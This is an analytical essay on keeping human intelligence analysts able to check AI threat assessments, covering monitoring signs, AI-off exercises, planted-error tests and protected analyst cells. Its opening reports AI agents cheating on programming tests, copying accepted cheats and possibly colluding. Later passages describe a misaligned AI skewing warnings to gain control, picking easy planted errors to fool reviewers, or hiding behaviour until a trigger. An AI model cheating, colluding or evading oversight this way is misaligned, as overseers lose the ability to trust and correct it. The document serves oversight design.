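In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although it was the same model as the agents whose work it reviewed. This is strong evidence that an AI can catch another AI's misconduct when the misconduct is visible in the work. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, nearly all of them after the reviewer had rejected that cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, compared with 82% for a cheat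 labelled as accepted.

The results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so choosing a model by its developer does not guarantee that it won't cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, most of the agents ran on a single model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. In the networks, no agent cheated on the next problem.

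Nobody has shown that the same thing happens in intelligence work, but the experiments are a reason to give a second AI the question and the raw archive without the first AI's answer, as a faction should do with a human analyst. Otherwise, an assessment that headquarters has already accepted could influence the system meant to check it. Vaid also cites research on AI agents that collude, so a faction can't assume that two AIs will expose each other.

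A false assessment can also be harder to catch than a cheat in a program. Vaid's reviewer could read the offending code, but in the border case the mistake is something the AI left out.

### When to defer and when to check

Deference is most reasonable when the AI answers the same kind of question often, someone independent of the AI scores its answers, and mistakes are easy to correct. Translating routine intercepts, counting ships in a harbour and choosing which pictures an analyst should open first can meet these conditions. A second AI is useful here because most errors will be accidental, and a sample of human translations can show how often both systems get the same passage wrong. Deference can also make sense when there is no time to check and waiting would be worse than acting on a mistake, as when a defence system intercepts an incoming shell.

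A human check is most useful when a question is rare, the answer depends on a rival's intentions, and the decision can't be undone. It is also more useful when the AI could gain from a particular answer, for instance if a warning of war would give it control of more satellites. A second AI with similar training could favour the same answer. For their check to help, analysts need to know something about the rival that the AI's training or sources might lack.

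One intelligence assessment can contain both kinds of question. In the border case, the president could reasonably accept the AI's count of fuel trucks. The same does not hold for its judgment of whether the neighbour intends to attack, even if the AI has the better record on such questions. A second AI that searched the archive might point to the picture of the depots, and the analyst could then open it herself, which would take a few minutes of her six hours.

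## Which signs show that a faction can no longer assess threats without the AI?

A president can let an AI count fuel trucks and have people judge whether an attack is coming, but only if those people can still make that judgement. The faction may not know whether they can, because people still sign the assessments and most of the assessments are still right.

A good record with the AI switched on is poor evidence of what people can do without it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation. In the model, an organisation with a mediocre automated checker detected 86.8% of errors while the checker worked and 75.0% when it first failed. An organisation with an excellent checker detected 99.3% while the checker worked, but only 21.5% when it failed, because its staff had stopped practising. These figures come from a model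 and are not estimates of any real agency's rates.

### Measures from other professions

Some professions already require people to prove that they have kept up their skills. According to Gan and Gan, an American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Every operator also takes a practical test each year. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

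Rules that tell analysts to practice without the AI help only if someone records how much they do it. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant automation does not maintain that skill. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so. An intelligence agency could end up in the same position if it doesn't track its analysts' unaided work.

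Intelligence analysts have no comparable public standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification exams for people who use AI in lethal operations and regular certification for their units, but this is a recommendation, not a tested measure. Gan and Gan describe their own assessment questions as "not a validated checklist". Agencies could collect data on all the signs in the table below, but nobody has shown that these signs predict failure in a crisis, and the warning levels are only starting points.

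| What is lost | Sign | How to measure it | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Experienced analysts for each subject | Count those who have assessed the subject without AI in the past year | Fewer than two |
| People | Age of the last trained cohort | Find the latest intake that learned the work without AI | Its members will leave before successors are ready |
| People | Vacancies in language and regional posts | Compare filled posts with a fixed list of needs | A post stays empty for over a year |
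| Information | Share of raw reporting that a person reads | Check access logs, counting the AI's selections separately | People read almost nothing the AI did not select |
| Information | Access without the AI | Ask analysts to find and open items with the AI off | They cannot do it |
| Time | Hours needed against hours allowed | Divide the first by the second for each major decision | Above 1 when nobody can undo the decision |
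| Judgement | Disagreement with the AI | Log reviewers' decisions and reasons | A sharp fall with no known improvement in the AI |
| Judgement | Accuracy of reviewers | Use cases with known answers | Reviewers miss more errors than the faction can accept |
| Judgement | Whether dissent reaches commanders | Follow a sample of dissents | Most stop lower down |

### Counting people

Staff counts are easy to get and every agency has them, but a total can hide a gap in one kind of work. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a large AI research conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 59.8% and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make decisions, rose by only 31.9%, so the average area chair's load grew from 11.6 submissions to 14.1. An agency could likewise hire many people to review AI reports while losing the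 few who can settle a dispute about a rival's intentions.

Staff counts can also exaggerate a loss. Many of the people who left ODNI, for example, returned to agencies that still use their skills. Vacancy rates are even easier to misread, because an agency that abolishes its empty Persian-language posts no longer has any vacancies in Persian. The comparison therefore needs a fixed list of what the faction must understand.

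A faction can estimate how long it has to train successors from the age of its youngest analysts who learned without AI. If they are 35, it may have two decades, but if they are 58, it may have only a few years and needs to start while they can still teach. It can't tell from their age whether they have kept in practice.

Skill tests can miss the problem among juniors. *AI as Teammate*, a 2026 paper on medical training, points out that a lost skill is fairly easy to detect because earlier tests showed that the person had it. A junior who never learned the skill has no such record, so her low scores could go unnoticed for years unless the agency compares them with what previous juniors could do at the same stage.

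Asking analysts how capable they feel is less reliable than testing them, though it is quicker. A three-round survey in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) found that people's confidence in solving difficult problems independently fell from 90.0% to 72.7%. They may have lost skill, or they may have become more realistic about what they could do before. Confidence can also rise when it shouldn't, as it did among the clinicians who abandoned correct answers for an AI's wrong ones.

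### Reading and reaching the raw material

The amount of raw reporting people read that the AI did not choose for them is a more useful sign than the share they read overall. If analysts read 2,000 of the week's two million items, all from the AI's list, they have learned nothing about the other 1,998,000. The overall share will nearly always be tiny, and it was small before AI too. A fall from 1% to 0.1% may only mean that the agency collects ten times as much.

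Analysts can partly test the AI's selection by reading a random sample of the items it rejected. If they read 300 and find nothing important, they can be fairly confident that fewer than about 1% of the rejected items matter, but out of two million items that could still be almost 20,000. If only ten pictures show the artillery shells in their depots, the sample has about a 0.15% chance of including one. To find a specific omission like this, somebody has to think of looking for it.

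Access needs a separate test, because an analyst may have permission to open an archive but be unable to use it without the AI. An examiner could switch off the AI and ask her for last week's pictures of a certain depot, or for an intercept in a language she does not read. If she needs the AI to find the pictures or translate the intercept, she doesn't have independent access. A test that gives her a file's reference number can mislead, because opening a known file is much easier than discovering that it exists. Even when someone has read the vital item, the decision-makers may never hear of it, as with the 2019 note about the school in Minab.

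### Timing the work

In the border case, the analyst needs two days for the check and has six hours, so the ratio of hours needed to hours allowed is 8. A ratio above 1 means the check will finish too late.

Averaging the ratio across decisions would hide the danger. If 95 decisions in a hundred have a ratio of 0.5 and the other five have a ratio of 8, the average is 0.875, which looks safe, but those five may be the warnings of war. The ratio can also improve because analysts shorten their assessments to meet the deadline, so somebody has to check what work they did.

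In civilian regulation, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, already expects organisations to watch the workload of people who review AI decisions. *Human review*, an ICO guide for audits, requires that reviewers have a manageable caseload and enough time, and that they be independent and able to influence senior decisions. The guide does not specify how many hours or cases would be too many.

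### What disagreement can and cannot show

A low rate of disagreement with the AI is ambiguous, and how often reviewers turn out to be right when they disagree may not distinguish a healthy agency from a failing one either. The table compares two invented agencies.

| Out of 1,000 AI assessments | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments that are wrong | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong assessments that reviewers reject | 18 | 18 |
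| Correct assessments that reviewers reject | 12 | 12 |
| Rate of disagreement | 3% | 3% |
| How often reviewers are right when they disagree | 60% | 60% |
| Share of wrong assessments that reviewers catch | 90% | 9% |

The agencies' disagreement logs would look identical. But of the 970 assessments that each agency's reviewers accepted, two are wrong at Agency A and 182 at Agency B. If investigators could establish the truth about 50 randomly chosen accepted assessments from each agency, they would expect to find about nine mistakes at Agency B and probably none at Agency A. Only by checking cases with known answers, including cases where everybody agreed, can investigators tell whether reviewers accept the AI's assessments because the AI is good or because the reviewers are passive.

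Research on human reliance on AI has run into the same problem. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and concluded that neither the rate at which people agree with an AI nor the rate at which they switch to its answer shows whether they were right to do so. Many recent studies use two other measures, for which people must record their own answer before they see the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for them, which in words are:

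- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched;
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Suppose an analyst starts out wrong in 40 cases where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer in 30 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 75%. If she starts out right in 10 cases where the AI is wrong and keeps her answer in only 4, her relative self-reliance is 40%, which should worry her agency. A faction needs both numbers, because an analyst could score 100% on self-reliance by always ignoring the AI.

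Neither measure covers cases where the analyst and the AI start with the same wrong answer. Analysts who learned the subject from the AI's reports could therefore score well while sharing its mistakes. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people, and that researchers have not agreed on which measures to use. The measures are respectable research tools, but an agency could not yet adopt them as standards.

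According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. A careful reviewer who often agrees with a good AI could avoid being flagged by showing which sources she opened and which other explanations she considered.

Managers' descriptions are a poor substitute for evidence of how decisions are made in practice. When the ICO examined automated recruitment tools, most employers thought the software only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that it was making the decisions without meaningful human involvement.

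People also disagree less when they are afraid. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and lost security clearances are teaching American intelligence staff to keep quiet. A survey by the CIA's ombudsman may pick this up. It asks staff whether politics is undermining the objectivity of their analysis, and the number who are concerned has risen significantly since President Trump's second term began, according to an Atlantic article summarised in Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026). The agency has not published the results, and the survey covers political pressure, not AI. A similar survey could ask whether analysts feel free to contradict the AI.

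Surveys measure whether analysts feel able to dissent. An inspector could check whether anyone listens to them by tracing twenty written dissents to find out who received each one and whether it arrived before the decision. This would miss analysts who never put their disagreement in writing, so an agency with few written dissents needs the survey as well.

### AI-off exercises

An AI-off exercise, in which analysts must produce an assessment without any AI system, is the most direct test of how well a faction could assess threats if it stopped trusting its AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a study of how firms keep up workers' skills, proposes measuring skills in the same way, by having workers do tasks without AI and repeat them after periods of heavy AI use.

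The examiners first need cases whose answers they know but the analysts do not. They randomly choose which cases the analysts assess with the AI and which without it, and they score the AI alone on the same cases. Comparing the results shows how much the people and the AI each contribute. The examiners also record missed threats, false alarms, and how long each assessment took.

Random division matters because differences between the groups being compared can look like a loss of skill. Margondai and colleagues note that in the Polish colonoscopy study, patients seen before and after the AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how often doctors find growths. An agency that gave its analysts easy cases one year and hard ones the next would have the same problem.

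The examiners must also decide which of the AI's functions to turn off. If they remove its written assessments but keep its search, translation and ranking, they are testing whether analysts can reason from material the AI selected. That test is useful, but good results would not show that the analysts could assess threats if they suspected the whole system.

Few intelligence questions have known answers. Old crises provide some, but experienced analysts remember how those crises ended. Narrow questions, such as which brigade left its base, often get answers within days, but skill at these may not carry over to judging a government's intentions. Recent mistakes also provide cases with known answers. In spring 2026 the US military drew up plans to act on a false report, produced using AI, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and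 Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Examiners could give the raw material to analysts who had never heard of the case, and show the false report to only half of them. Collections of known mistakes are biased, though, because they leave out the mistakes nobody caught.

An exercise announced weeks ahead, with the best team and a quiet schedule, measures the agency's best performance. Even a pass may not be enough, because skill continues to fade until new training takes effect. In Gan and Gan's example, staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training starts to help four periods after the AI fails. To stay good enough throughout, staff must begin with 1.372 times the skill they need (1 ÷ 0.9³). An agency that only just passes would fall below its own standard before the new training took effect.

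Poor scores on exercises done without the AI are an obvious warning. Repeated cancellations of these exercises are another, since an agency that can never let its analysts work without the AI for two days already depends on it heavily.

### Planted errors

An exercise with the AI turned off tests whether people can work without it. To see whether they catch its mistakes while it is running, examiners use a planted-error test, in which they mix false AI assessments with correct ones and count how many of the false ones the reviewers reject.

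Airports routinely measure this. Their X-ray machines add pictures of guns, knives and bombs to images of real luggage and record whether the security officer notices. Under European Union rules, officers at many airports who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the planted items.

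That figure may overstate how well officers perform. In a sample of the planted pictures, 51 officers judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers could learn to spot the fakes instead of the weapons. Planting also means that officers see threats more often than they otherwise would, and people miss a larger share of threats when they are rare. An analyst who sees a false report every day will look harder than one who has not seen any for three years.

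*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports a small test with an AI that gives opinions. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos on several scales, then saw the AI's scores and said whether they agreed with them. The researchers had secretly changed some of the scores by at least two points out of five. Participants flagged 44% of the 26 planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest, so a test with only the largest errors would have overstated how well they catch errors in general.

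In the same experiment, participants' answers about agreement show that they could often tell good advice from bad, but their switch rates hardly reflected this. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases where the AI was right.

Tests for intelligence work should also include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best one caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were passages that Litvak had deleted. Those reviewers were machines, but Skitka's students also missed events that their aid did not announce. An agency that plants only false statements could score well and still be unable to notice missing shells.

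Planting a false warning of attack during a real crisis would be reckless, since the warning might reach the president. Examiners can use a separate practice stream, or withdraw each planted report as soon as the reviewer has answered. They should also write the errors and keep the scores without help from the AI being tested. If a misaligned AI chose the errors, it could choose ones that are easy to spot, and the faction would conclude that its reviewers were alert.

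### How much a small test can tell

Suppose reviewers catch 6 of 20 planted errors, or 30%. The 95% confidence interval for their true rate, the share they would catch over a very long series of similar errors, runs from about 12% to 54%. If the true rate were 12%, reviewers would catch six or more out of 20 only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 54%, they would catch six or fewer about as rarely. Any rate in between is reasonably consistent with the result.

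| Planted errors caught | Share caught | Range for the true rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 12% to 54% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 200 | 30% | 24% to 37% |

A faction with the first result can't tell whether its reviewers catch most errors or about one in eight. Changes over time are just as hard to detect. If the reviewers caught 10 of 20 errors last year and 6 of 20 this year, chance could easily explain the drop (p = 0.33). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 50% to 30%, the faction would need about 93 planted errors in each test. With an equal number of correct cases mixed in and two hours for each assessment, one test would take about 370 hours, or more than a day and a half for a team of twenty working 12-hour shifts.

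The ranges are also valid only if each result is independent. If five analysts each review the same four errors, the agency has 20 results from only four errors, and one unusually easy error could produce five of the catches.

Even a small test can reveal a very low detection rate. Reviewers who catch none of 20 errors almost certainly have a true detection rate below 17%. By the same reasoning, a perfect score shows only that the rate is probably above 83%.

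A catch rate also means little without the rate of false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Gan and Gan combine the two in a standard measure from psychology, called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct cases rejected)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. A team that catches 50% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct cases has a d′ of 1.645, as does a team that catches 78.9% and wrongly rejects 20%. The two teams are equally good at telling true from false, but the second objects more readily. During a crisis, a faction may prefer the second team if it can investigate the extra false alarms.

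### From early signs to late ones

The signs will probably appear in roughly this order, though nobody has followed an agency through the whole decline:

1. Junior analysts only edit AI drafts and no longer write first assessments themselves.
2. The agency has no record of how much work people do without AI, and it keeps postponing AI-off exercises.
3. Language and regional posts stay empty, and the last analysts who learned without AI approach retirement.
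4. Analysts read only what the AI selects, and cannot search the archive without it.
5. An independent assessment takes longer than most important decisions allow.
6. Reviewers rarely disagree with the AI and miss most planted errors.
7. Analysts fail an AI-off exercise, or the agency has nobody who could take part.
8. Nobody can say what evidence would show that the AI is wrong.

The signs can appear in a different order. A purge or a missile strike could remove a subject's experts overnight, while the remaining juniors still write their own drafts. An early sign may also be harmless on its own. A junior who edits AI drafts but also writes her own assessments could be learning well.

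The early signs are easy to observe but uncertain, while the later ones are clearer but leave less time to respond. It therefore makes sense to check staffing and access figures every month, since they are easy to collect, and to run the more demanding tests when those figures worsen.

The last sign is that analysts cannot say what they would expect to see if the AI were mistaken, or who could go and look. Someone can check this by asking them before a major decision, but they have to answer without the AI, because it could supply a fluent reply to that question too. A staff that can still assess threats itself can be quite specific about its AI's limits. For example, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that after using AI in a realistic exercise in April, a US Army brigade thought the tools sped up orders but were poor at working out courses of action, which still needed skilled people.

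In the border case, an analyst who replies that the shells would still be in their depots gives the president something to check, even if the analyst has no time to search the archive. If the analyst can only reply that the AI is usually right, another six hours would probably not help her.

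## What would keep independent analysis alive during a conflict, and at what cost?

An analyst who knows that the shells should have left their depots still needs time and access to check whether they did. A faction at war could protect a few people who have that time and access. It could also change how its other analysts use AI, so that more of them keep judging for themselves. Evidence for most of these measures comes from other fields, because nobody has published a trial in an intelligence agency at war.

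### A protected cell

A protected cell is a small group of analysts who assess a rival from raw reporting without using the suspected AI. It guards against losing both the analysts and their access to that reporting. The cell needs its own copy of the archive, and search and translation tools that do not run on the same AI. It also needs to be able to choose some of what the satellites photograph.

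The analysts' distance from the AI matters as well as their skill. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI systems that write and test software, argues that people are not naturally independent of a machine, because they adopt its assumptions as they read its output and start to make similar mistakes. An agency that staffed the cell with whoever was free that week would get people who had spent months reading the AI's reports.

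The cell could also draw on human sources. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, argues that human sources will become more important as AI floods other channels with fabrications. A case officer can test a source's reliability over time and use the source to corroborate intercepts and pictures. But Mulligan, who used to work for the CIA, warns that sources can now use AI to invent plausible reports and forge supporting documents.

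Staff are the main resource the cell needs. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, hope to repeat the saving from Maven, which let 20 people do targeting work that had taken 2,000. They also list as a risk the pressure to cut the people and time available for complex judgements. Adding 40 people who work without AI would still leave such a team 97% smaller than the old staff. But those 40 could do only a fraction of the old work, and they would include experienced analysts whom other offices also want.

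### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Most analysts will continue to use the AI, but an agency can require them to record their own conclusion before they see the AI's. Experiments have had mixed results on how well this works.

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people accepted less wrong advice if they had to answer before seeing it, but its own experiment found the opposite. About 300 people looked at the records of 15 university students and predicted which would drop out. An AI also made a prediction for each student and got four wrong. The odds of accepting wrong advice were about 58% higher for people who had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction than for those who saw it at once. They seemed more open to the AI's suggestion because they had already put effort into a first answer. The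 participants were members of the public working on an imaginary case, so analysts might behave differently.

In one of the three experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), some people saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own. They followed the AI's advice less often than people who saw its answer from the start, but they also rejected more good advice, and their overall accuracy did not measurably change.

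In all these experiments, people could replace their first answer. An agency can keep the first answer on file, so that the president sees it even if the analyst later replaces it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

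The researchers simulated this procedure with data from earlier experiments on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The results were much worse when the AI was wrong, with the procedure about 12 points less accurate than showing people the advice and 17 points less than people working alone. The second person often made the same mistake as the AI, and together they outvoted a colleague who had been right.

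The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. If the gains and losses per case stayed the same, the procedure would beat ordinary advice whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. A misaligned AI could easily be right that often and still mislead the president about an attack. An agency that suspects its AI should therefore keep the separate judgements but not give the AI a vote. If the analyst and the AI disagreed, the agency would look for more evidence, such as a picture of the depots. If they agreed that an attack was coming, it would still look for evidence against it.

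The AI could also help analysts find evidence without giving them its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw a wrong AI judgement with its evidence and reasoning had about half the odds of answering correctly that unaided people had. The drop was too small to distinguish from chance when they saw no judgement, or when they saw a judgement with nothing to support it. A persuasive argument may therefore do as much harm as the conclusion.

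Judging first added about a fifth to the time people needed in the student experiment, and an analyst who has to go back to raw reporting would need far more extra time. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people worked through a problem step by step with an AI. Working this way helped on difficult tasks when the AI's advice was misleading, but it was mentally tiring and led some people to reject good advice.

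### Regular practice without AI

Practice protects skill, and aviation has the longest experience with this. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The crew's actions stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Kahn and colleagues report that a flurry of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to understand what was happening. The crash raised concern that automation was eroding pilots' skills.

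American regulators have encouraged more manual flying. Since 2019 they have also required airline pilots to practise emergencies in a simulator, including flying by hand with unreliable speed readings and recovering from a full stall. Crashes from these emergencies are too rare to show how many the training has prevented. Still, the rule is a useful model for intelligence agencies because it makes pilots rehearse failures they would almost never meet on a normal flight. The equivalent for analysts would be an exercise simulating a surprise mobilisation, with the AI switched off.

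In 2006, the US Navy ended training in celestial navigation, which uses the sun and stars to find a ship's position, because satellite navigation was much easier. It resumed the training for ships' navigators in 2011 and for Naval Academy students in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. The Navy did not have to start from nothing, because the method was in textbooks and the US Merchant Marine Academy had continued to teach it. But the Naval Academy's new course lasted only a few hours, enough to learn the basics but not to become proficient.

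Independent analysis is a harder skill to preserve than celestial navigation, and a few hours of practice a year will not be enough. A navigator can check a star sighting against the satellite position the same night, but an analyst may never learn what a rival intended.

Practising without AI also takes analysts' time away from the war. If every analyst worked one day in ten without AI, the agency would lose some output and might still lose the skill, since in the earlier skill model that share was too small to sustain a corps even in peacetime. This favours concentrating the practice in the protected cell and sending juniors there for months at a time to learn from its members.

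### Training in how AI fails

Training can warn analysts against trusting the AI too much. Students in Skitka's study followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about the two kinds of automation error. Kupfer and colleagues found in 2023 that people choosing job candidates checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly if they knew it might be wrong, but stressing their responsibility for the decision made no significant difference. Tatasciore and Loft gave people managing unmanned vehicles feedback meant to correct their level of trust, but it did not help.

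*All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) recommends that analysts learn to ask which questions an AI tool can answer, whether its training data resemble the present case, and what its output represents. They would not need to learn how to build such tools. The essay also says that many intelligence questions concern events with no close precedent, so analysts will still need traditional training in reasoning under uncertainty.

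A short course on how AI fails costs little, but it could make analysts overconfident. In the nine-country survey by Horowitz and Kahn, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. The West Point cadets did better than the public, perhaps because of years of military training, which a faction at war has no time to provide. Even an analyst who knows how AI fails has to know about the neighbour's army to tell which warning is false.

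### A separate route for dissent

Dissenting analysts need a way to reach leaders without going through the people they disagree with. After Israel's intelligence service failed to foresee the 1973 war, its military intelligence directorate set up a devil's advocate unit, known by an Aramaic phrase that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, who once led the directorate's research division, described in 2007 how the unit's experienced officers criticised other departments' assessments and wrote papers arguing the opposite. They sent these papers directly to the head of military intelligence and to senior decision makers.

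The unit still existed in October 2023, when Israeli intelligence failed to foresee Hamas's attack. A leader can ignore a contrary paper, especially if it comes from people who are supposed to disagree with everything. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than people playing devil's advocate. But a colonel dismissed the Unit 8200 analyst's warning about Hamas's exercise even though she was sincere.

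A better rule might require the president, before ordering a strike, to read any signed dissent and write down what evidence would show that it was right. This would take a few minutes of the president's time, plus the time needed to look for that evidence.

Dissenters can also be wrong, and one who could overrule everyone else might start a war too. In 1976 the US government asked a group of outside experts, called Team B, to challenge the CIA's estimates of Soviet forces. The CIA later revised some of its judgements, but Team B had exaggerated several Soviet programmes.

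### More time to decide

None of these measures helps if the president has to act before the analysts finish. Some agreements can provide more time. Under the Vienna Document, a set of military transparency rules for Europe and Central Asia, states must give at least 42 days' notice of exercises involving 9,000 or more troops. In the border case, the president would have learned about the exercise weeks earlier from such a notice, without relying on the AI.

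A state can break the agreement or misuse it. In February 2022 Ukraine invoked the agreement to ask Russia to explain its troops near the border, and Russia did not answer. Russia's refusal was evidence, though not proof, that an invasion was coming, and Ukraine obtained it without any AI.

A faction can also arrange its forces so that it does not have to strike first. If it spreads its aircraft over many airfields and protects its fuel, it can survive the first attack, so it has time to check a warning before responding. These measures are expensive. A rival could also mistake dispersal during a crisis for preparations to attack, so it is safer to disperse the aircraft in advance. Even then, some people may die because the president waited for a check on a warning that turned out to be true.

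### Recommendations for an honest AI and for a suspected one

Most published advice assumes that the AI is honest but can make mistakes. CSET wants commanders to specify the circumstances in which their staff may use a decision-support system, and to appoint officers to record its failures. Its main concerns are poor data, unfamiliar conditions and excessive trust. If commanders suspected the AI of dishonesty, they would also have to consider whether it could gain from a particular answer, and keep the record of failures where it could not alter it.

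The National Intelligence University researcher who worried about mentoring also wants analysts to mark which parts of an assessment came from AI and describe their prompts. The researcher would keep formal dissent procedures mandatory and have agencies use several AI models to avoid relying on one view, though the models could still share the same blind spots. If the text were marked, the president would know that an AI had written the paragraph about fuel trucks but would not learn about the missing shells. Analysts would also have to say who chose the evidence.

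Scholars who study decisions to go to war have proposed role-playing exercises, expert briefings just before major decisions, and teams whose job is to challenge the AI. They want these teams close enough to leaders to be heard, but not so close that they adopt the institution's views. Allies could also challenge an assessment, although they would need different sources and a different AI. The scholars also propose treating the AI as another analyst, ideally an argumentative one, but this could backfire with a misaligned system by giving it more chances to persuade people.

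Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that a misaligned AI could behave normally in tests and then act against its operators when a particular trigger appears. They recommend stress tests in realistic simulations, human-readable records of the AI's reasoning, and a named person responsible for each engagement. These measures might expose a bad system before a war. But a model's written reasoning can leave out part of what influenced it, and tests may not settle the suspicion that it is misaligned. The faction would then still need people who can assess the rival themselves.

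### Choosing what the cell checks

Suppose a protected cell has 12 analysts who each work a 12-hour shift, or 144 hours a day in total. If they use half of that time to keep their own records of the neighbour's forces, 72 hours remain. A full assessment of a warning might take 24 hours of work, so the cell could complete three a day, while the AI might produce 5,000 items.

One way to choose is to estimate how much harm an hour of checking would prevent. This is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the check catches the mistake, times the harm the mistake would cause, divided by the hours the check takes. All the numbers in the table are invented.

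| Judgement | Chance the AI is wrong | Chance the check catches it | Harm if nobody does | Hours needed | Harm prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fuel trucks | 5% | 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Use of a building on a target list | 1% | 90% | 500 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Warning of an attack | 10% | 60% | 10,000 | 24 | 25 |

The warning of an attack comes first, although checking it takes longest and is least likely to succeed. It would still come first if the harm were half as large. The building comes second because somebody can check it quickly with a recent photograph. Other staff could do that, leaving the cell free to check warnings.

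A faction that distrusts its AI should not rely on the AI's usual error rate when the AI could benefit from the answer. People should also decide before the crisis which judgements will get a full assessment, so that the AI cannot influence the choice. These judgements could include any warning that might lead to a first strike or a general mobilisation, and any that would give the AI more authority.

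That list would still not catch an AI that hid a real attack, because there would be no warning to check. The cell should assess every week whether the neighbour is preparing to attack, whatever the AI reports. The weekly work would also keep its records of the depots up to date in case of a sudden warning. The cell could add a few randomly chosen subjects, so that the AI could not reliably predict which reports people would examine.

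### Would a faction under attack raid the reserve?

A peacetime rule that reserves analysts for independent work may be dropped as soon as a war goes badly. A commander who is losing ground will see a dozen experienced analysts duplicating the AI's work and want to reassign them to finding targets. Germany similarly took instructors from its flying schools during the Battle of Stalingrad to meet immediate needs.

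An agreed minimum can at least make the reserve harder to draw down. In May 1940, with France collapsing, British leaders wanted to send more fighter aircraft there. Hugh Dowding, who led the fighter force, reminded the Air Ministry in writing that its own minimum for defending Britain was 52 squadrons, and that he had the equivalent of 36 left. The government still sent some more fighters, but within days Churchill ruled that no more squadrons should leave the country.

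Dowding had an easier argument to make than an intelligence chief would, because everyone could see the danger of having too few fighters. The cell would be easier to defend if leaders used its work every week. It could also include retired analysts, university specialists or allied staff, whom a commander cannot easily reassign. They would need security clearances, and sharing raw intelligence with them would increase the risk of leaks.

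Sometimes the commander will be right to ask for the cell's analysts. If enemy troops are about to break through, finding their artillery may matter more than a second opinion about what will happen next month. The faction could then lend out most of the cell for a fixed period, but keep at least two analysts on the main rival. Until the others return, each AI warning that reaches the president should include a note on whether anyone has checked it independently.
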